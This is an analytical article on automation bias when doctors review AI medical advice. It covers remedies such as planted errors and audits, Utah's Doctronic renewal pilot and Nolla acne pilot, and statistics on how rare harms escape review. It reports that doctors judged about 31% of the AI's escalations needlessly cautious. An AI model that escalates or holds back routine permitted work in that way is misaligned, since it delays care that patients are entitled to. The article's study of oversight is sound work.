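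The 7.6-point figure is an average over all cases, so it can't show what happened when the light was wrong. Qazi's team planned to analyse the colours separately, and that analysis matters more than the average for deciding whether the light is safe to use.

Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a doctor without a warning light catches 20 of them. With the light, she catches 80% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others, because she relaxes when the light isn't red. If the light marks 40 of the 50 errors red, she catches 33. If it marks only 15, she catches about 16, fewer than without it. With these invented figures, the light helps only if it marks at least 22 of the errors red.

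*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a study of decisions in organisations, gives some idea of how people respond to misplaced confidence. People given wrong advice were right 45.1% of the time when the AI expressed low confidence and 40.4% when it expressed high confidence. The effect of the AI's confidence fell just short of statistical significance. If real, it would resemble what Chanda and colleagues found with citations.

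Showing an AI's uncertainty can also affect how long a check takes. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes a randomized trial of a mock medication check, a task closer to treatment than those in the other studies here. Pharmacists were slower with an AI that showed no uncertainty than with no AI. They were fastest with an AI that showed its uncertainty, except when that AI wrongly told them to reject a correctly filled medicine. This exception is reassuring because the AI's mistake at least made them slow down.

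### Reminders of responsibility

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether doctors do better when software reminds them who is responsible. Ninety-six doctors in China diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam. They gave their own diagnosis first, then saw one from GPT-5.2 with its reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their answer; otherwise they went on to the next case.

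The researchers divided the doctors into four groups of 24. The control group received no statement about responsibility. The second group read that the doctor was fully responsible for the outcome, and the third read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. Doctors in the fourth group saw reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
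|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

The reminders at disagreement led to about one extra correct diagnosis in every ten cases. Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, which casts some doubt on laws that rely on a signature to make doctors careful. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and its patients were imaginary, so doctors faced no risk of being sued.

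It isn't clear that the reminders helped doctors catch the AI's errors. Doctors who saw them agreed with the AI more, and changed their answers more often, than the control group. GPT-5.2 probably got most of these exam-style cases right, so the reminders may have helped mainly by making doctors more willing to accept good advice. The equal-responsibility group changed their answers about as often but ended up less accurate than the control group. This is hard to explain and may be due to chance, since the groups were small.

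The wording of the reminders could matter as much as their timing, because doctors in the other two responsibility groups also saw a prompt before confirming their answers.

Liu and Wu recorded their plan publicly before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The journal judged the risk of bias low and made an exception to its rules, but warned readers to assess the results carefully. Liu and Wu also note that alert fatigue could make the reminders less effective over time.

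More fundamentally, a reminder triggered by disagreement can't catch an error that the doctor and the AI share. In the lisinopril example, a doctor who worked from the medication list alone would probably also choose to add a second drug. Because that choice would match the AI's recommendation, no reminder would appear, and nobody would ask about the amlodipine.

Questions might work better than reminders in such a case. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from an AI made people more likely to follow its advice when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. A prompt like "When did she last take amlodipine?" would direct the doctor to the one fact the record can't confirm. The software would have to show this question even when its recommendation matched the doctor's. Designers would also need to choose a few good questions, so that the prompts don't become another alert that doctors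 dismiss.

### Planting errors in the daily workload

Training clinicians is an alternative to changing the software. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a course on AI, but flawed advice still seems to have misled them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends a more practical kind of training, in which clinicians face deliberately wrong AI advice in simulations.

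A hospital could go further and plant wrong recommendations in doctors' real queues. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener learns after responding that it was a test. The hospital's software would have to cancel the planted order as soon as the doctor signed it, and if that safeguard failed, the order could harm a patient.

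By planting errors among the AI's recommendations, a hospital could measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches, which it can't learn from how often she agrees with the AI. The planted errors might also keep her alert. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and the hospital plants one error in every 100, she will meet errors about 11 times as often as she would without planting. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, that should make her watch more closely.

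It would take a long time to measure how well an individual doctor catches planted errors. A doctor who reviews 600 recommendations a month would see six of them, so she would need more than three months to see 20. If she caught 12 of those, her detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%, which is too wide to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. A department of ten such doctors would see 60 planted errors a month, so the hospital could judge its review process much sooner than it could judge any one doctor.

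The hospital would also have to check how much good advice a doctor rejects, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Feedback on planted errors also does not guarantee improvement. Participants in Choudhury's study received feedback after every case and still accepted many wrong recommendations.

Weapons in luggage are also easier to imitate than many clinical errors. A hospital can plant a dangerous drug interaction or a tenfold overdose, but it can't easily simulate a real patient having stopped her tablets in April. A good score on planted errors would therefore be weak evidence that doctors ask patients the right questions.

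### Auditing approved decisions

In an audit, a second clinician rereads a sample of recommendations that the first one approved. This finds the AI's real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant as a test. The Kenyan doctors who reviewed consultations that used AI Consult did this kind of review.

Audits need large samples when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time and the doctor catches half of its errors. Then about five in every 1,000 approved recommendations are wrong, and a random audit of 200 approvals has more than a one in three chance of finding no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 600.

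A hospital could save effort by auditing the riskiest approvals first, such as those that a doctor signed within a few seconds or that a different AI disputes. It would still need a random sample to estimate how often errors get through, because the risky cases aren't typical.

Auditors make mistakes too, and most of the Kenyan records had only one reviewer. Auditors who see the same record as the doctor will also miss any facts it leaves out, unless they phone some of the patients. An audit helps the patient whose case is sampled only if it happens before the treatment causes harm.

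### Limiting the number of cases

A hospital could also limit how many recommendations each doctor reviews. A doctor with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the limit should be 120 a day, which leaves no time for breaks. A health system that produces 1,000 recommendations a day would need more than eight doctors reviewing full time.

The case for a limit is strongest where doctors approve recommendations without checking them because they have no time. However, time pressure barely changed how often people followed wrong advice in experiments by Choudhury's and Rosbach's teams. Neither experiment imitated a long day with a growing queue, so they are weak evidence against a limit. They do suggest that extra time won't help much if the doctor uses it to reread a convincing explanation.

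### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Measured effect | Setting | Untested weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions, compared with 64% | 199 lay people choosing food online | Whether the effect lasts in daily clinical work |
| Doctor decides before seeing the AI's answer | 82%, compared with 85% when the AI went first; difference not significant | 70 US doctors, written diagnostic cases | Whether it helps doctors reject dangerous advice |
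| Accuracy figure and traffic light | 7.6 points higher | 72 doctors, six written cases, three with planted errors | Errors that the rating models share |
| Statement that the doctor is fully responsible | 0.4 points higher; not significant | 48 doctors in two groups, written diagnostic cases | Whether real legal risk has more effect |
| Reminders at disagreement | 12.5 points higher | 48 doctors in two groups, written diagnostic cases | Errors the doctor and AI share; alert fatigue |
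| Training in AI | Flawed advice still lowered scores by 14 points relative to accurate advice | 44 trained doctors in Pakistan, written diagnostic cases | How untrained doctors would have done |
| Planted errors | Not measured in these trials | Proposed for doctors' daily queues | Whether catching planted errors predicts catching real ones |
| Audits of approvals | Found 67 consultations in which officers seemed to adopt harmful advice; effect on later errors not measured | 1,469 consultations in Kenya | Errors that don't show in the record |
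| Caseload limits | Time limits barely changed how often people accepted wrong advice | Two experiments with short countdowns | The effect of a full day's queue |

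## Dropping the doctor's sign-off: the argument and Utah's trials

Planted errors, audits and caseload limits are meant to improve the doctor's review. Some companies and officials would rather drop that review for routine treatment, and Utah has set up trials that are supposed to do so in stages.

The argument for dropping the doctor's sign-off is that review can itself harm patients. Doctors reject some sound advice, and once an AI makes few enough mistakes, those rejections can do more harm than doctors prevent by catching its errors, as the sign-off arithmetic showed. Review also takes time. If a man's antidepressant runs out on Friday evening and nobody looks at his renewal request until Tuesday, he may have withdrawal symptoms over the weekend while he waits for a check that was unlikely to find a problem.

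### Do doctors improve on the AI's answer?

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. They gave 92 doctors five written cases about managing a patient's care, and let half the doctors use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. That half scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

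GPT-4 working alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. GPT-4 scored 0.9 points higher, but with only five cases, the results are consistent with the doctors making its answers anywhere from 9 points worse to 7 points better. The trial is indirect evidence about sign-off because the doctors consulted GPT-4 however they liked and were not asked to approve or reject a finished plan.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse.

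Newer medical studies mostly fit that pattern. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who used the AI scored no higher than the AI alone. When doctors edited AMIE's notes, an expert panel thought the edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better. But critical care doctors did much better than the sepsis AI in complex cases, where its advice was poor.

It matters which cases go without a doctor's review, because an AI can be better than doctors on average and still need them for complex patients. Average scores are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

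### What a written case leaves out

Whoever writes a test case has already questioned the patient and decided which facts matter. A doctor in a clinic has to do that herself, and may notice that the patient is out of breath or has lost weight. In a letter to Utah's medical licensing board, the American College of Physicians, which represents internists, likewise argues that a prescription renewal may be a chance to spot a worsening condition. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a simpler objection, that Doctronic's AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while a pharmacist can.

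This is a good argument for seeing patients but a weaker one for sign-off, because a doctor who approves renewals from a queue doesn't see the patient either. In the lisinopril example, an AI that asked the woman which tablets she was taking would have found out about the amlodipine, while a doctor who signed from the record would have missed it. An AI interview can't replace the examination and the blood test, but a remote reviewer can't provide those either without calling the patient in.

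### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules so a company can test a product. Its pilot with Doctronic began in January 2026. The AI can renew prescriptions for drugs such as lisinopril, metformin, sertraline and apixaban for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot renew controlled drugs or injections. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal costs the patient $4.

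The October 2025 agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had.
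4. It either approves the renewal or *escalates* the case, meaning that it hands it to a doctor. It must escalate if the answers conflict, the case is complicated, or the drug may be causing harm.
5. The pharmacist sees that the order came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The agreement removes the doctor's sign-off in three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

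A doctor's name stays on the prescription even in the third phase, when usually no doctor has looked at it. Under the agreement, Utah won't enforce certain professional conduct rules against a Doctronic clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber, though patients can still sue. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the non-enforcement clause.

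### When the first phase ends

Published accounts differ on how many cases doctors must approve before the AI can send renewals by itself. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the threshold as the first 250 patients, while Medical Economics (2026) gives it as 250 decisions in each drug class.

The signed agreement set the threshold for the second phase at 250 patients in total, but the parties later changed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. Before each move, Doctronic must also meet its performance benchmarks and the office must give its approval.

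The change makes the first phase much longer. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular and women's health drugs. If the groups follow those classes, doctors will have to approve about 2,250 renewals before the last group leaves the first phase.

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing the pilot required a new decision by the state. The results so far therefore come from an AI whose work was checked by a doctor, and they can't show how patients fare without that check.

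### What the agreement rate leaves out

The state's data for the first five months, described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, cover both kinds of decision:

| The AI's decision | Share of cases | What the reviewing doctor thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | Agreed in 91%; wanted more information in 9% |
| Escalate to a doctor | 28% | Agreed in 69%; found the AI too cautious in 31% |

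In about 6% of all cases, the AI recommended renewal but the doctor wanted more information, and in about 9%, the AI escalated the case but the doctor found that too cautious.

Doctronic often cites a higher figure of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed any renewal the first didn't approve, and the 97% counts every case in which either doctor agreed with the AI. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate. A second review of the renewals that the first doctor approved might have lowered it, because the first doctor and the AI could have made the same mistake in some of them.

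The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which needed a high agreement rate to move to the next phase, though that doesn't mean they were biased. They also judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to learn that a patient's kidneys were failing, both it and the doctor could wrongly approve the renewal.

In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah gave its licensing board a more useful comparison: doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement with the AI was ordinary variation between doctors. But it isn't evidence that the renewals were right, since doctors working from the same incomplete information will tend to agree.

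Later figures are less favorable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and the radio station KUER published the results on October 22, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the AI recommending renewal 72% of the time, unless many requests ended before it made a recommendation.

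If fewer than 600 requests ended in a filled prescription, at most two drug groups can have reached 250. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking Doctronic's data for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on safety concerns. Doctronic reports no adverse events.

The AI's caution helps protect patients, but Doctronic may reduce it. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Every such change would weaken the existing evidence, because doctors reviewed cases from a more cautious version.

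### The licensing board asks for a halt

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical decision, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without one, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

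The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) said the pilot was already operating safely because several medical professionals had vetted it and a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It described the board's role as advisory and invited the board to help examine the data. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The reply was a reasonable defence of the first phase. But the board objected to renewals without a doctor's assessment, and those are the pilot's goal. If the pilot is safe because of a doctor's review, its safety can't justify removing that review. To justify the later phases, the state would need evidence that the AI's decisions were good before doctors corrected them.

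Bressman (2026) criticised Utah's approach to regulation in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. He told the Associated Press that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The main evidence at the time was a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, but diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug still suits a patient.

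### Whether the AI must see the patient's records

In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' health records from their usual clinics. Those records would supply information missing from the pharmacy data, such as blood tests and blood pressure readings.

The office proposed a recommendation instead of a strict requirement. Doctronic would advise patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and would record the reason if a patient declined both. The office argued mainly that ordinary care often doesn't meet the stricter standard either. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people whose records they have never seen, and Utah pharmacists can issue some emergency refills without a prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude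 people who need the service most.

That comparison is fair within limits, which the office acknowledged. A pharmacist giving an emergency refill may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. The office also accepted that records matter most in the care of chronic disease, which is the kind of care Doctronic provides.

The office's other main argument, that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. The list in the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests, and the same memo proposes requiring a recent blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* critique quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues describe the problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

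The office did tighten the pilot in other ways. It had two drugs removed from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Patients can't rely on a company to answer for its AI if they have to accept terms like these before using it.

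### The FDA stands back

The federal exemption for decision-support software requires a professional who can review the basis of each recommendation. Software that sends out renewals without a doctor reviewing them first no longer fits that exemption, which seems to make it a medical device. But Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

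An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency hadn't authorized any AI chatbots, but wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Perrone describes the agency's approach as hands-off. Utah says its pilots don't affect the FDA's authority. In practice, a small state office decides whether the AI is ready to prescribe without a doctor, based mostly on data from the company.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

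Since October 2026, a second pilot has let an AI from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and start treatment, whereas Doctronic's AI can only continue a drug that a clinician has already chosen. Nolla's AI may prescribe only from a short list of approved treatments that patients apply to the skin.

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case, but this is true only until the sampling begins.

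Nolla's AI has the lower threshold even though its task is harder. It has to diagnose the patient, and no earlier prescription shows that the drug suits her. The lower threshold makes sense only because the likely harm is smaller. Most people whose skin reacts badly to an acne cream can stop using it, but a patient who bleeds into the brain on apixaban may not recover.

### How rare a harm could go unseen

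Suppose doctors review *n* cases and find no harmful decisions. If the AI makes a harmful decision in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*pn*)

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* cases without harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. The table gives this limit for each threshold, and the chance that a harm affecting one patient in 1,000 would not yet have appeared.

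| Point in the pilot | Cases reviewed | Harm could still be as common as | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla: approval before sending ends | 100 | 1 in 33 (3%) | 90% |
| Doctronic: approval before sending ends for a drug group | 250 | 1 in 83 (1.2%) | 78% |
| Nolla: review of every case ends | 500 | 1 in 167 (0.6%) | 61% |
| Doctronic: review of every case ends | 1,250 | 1 in 417 (0.24%) | 29% |

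The last row combines the 250 cases of the first phase with the 1,000 of the second. Even then, a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has more than a one in four chance of going unnoticed. If the AI later handled 100,000 renewals a year, that harm would affect about 100 people annually.

These limits are optimistic because they assume that reviewers recognise every harmful decision. If doctors catch only 40% of them, 250 reviewed cases provide about as much information as 100 cases with perfect review, and the upper limit rises back to 3%. Repeat customers also make the sample less informative. Doctronic says many people return for a second or third prescription, and three renewals for one healthy man provide less evidence than one renewal each for three different people.

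Grouping the drugs creates another gap. The agreement lists more than 35 cardiovascular drugs. If they form one group, 250 renewals average about seven per drug, and some drugs may have had none. Seven renewals without a problem can't rule out one that affects a third of the patients who take that drug.

The thresholds also take little account of how bad the harm would be. The threshold is 250 cases for each of Doctronic's drug groups, whether the drugs are eye drops or blood thinners, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it demands more evidence where a mistake would do more damage and be harder to undo. A threshold based on severity might end the doctor's approval for eye drops after 250 cases but keep it for blood thinners until 3,000 clean cases had brought the limit down to one in 1,000.

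Reviewing a sample of renewals is a slow way to find mistakes that the earlier phases missed. Suppose Doctronic's AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one dangerous mistake a month. If doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals, they will come across one of these mistakes about every 10 to 20 months, after the patient already has the tablets. Reports from patients and pharmacists could reveal a problem sooner, but only if someone connects the harm to the renewal. If a woman's kidneys slowly fail because of a drug that the AI keeps renewing, she and her hospital doctors may never suspect the drug.
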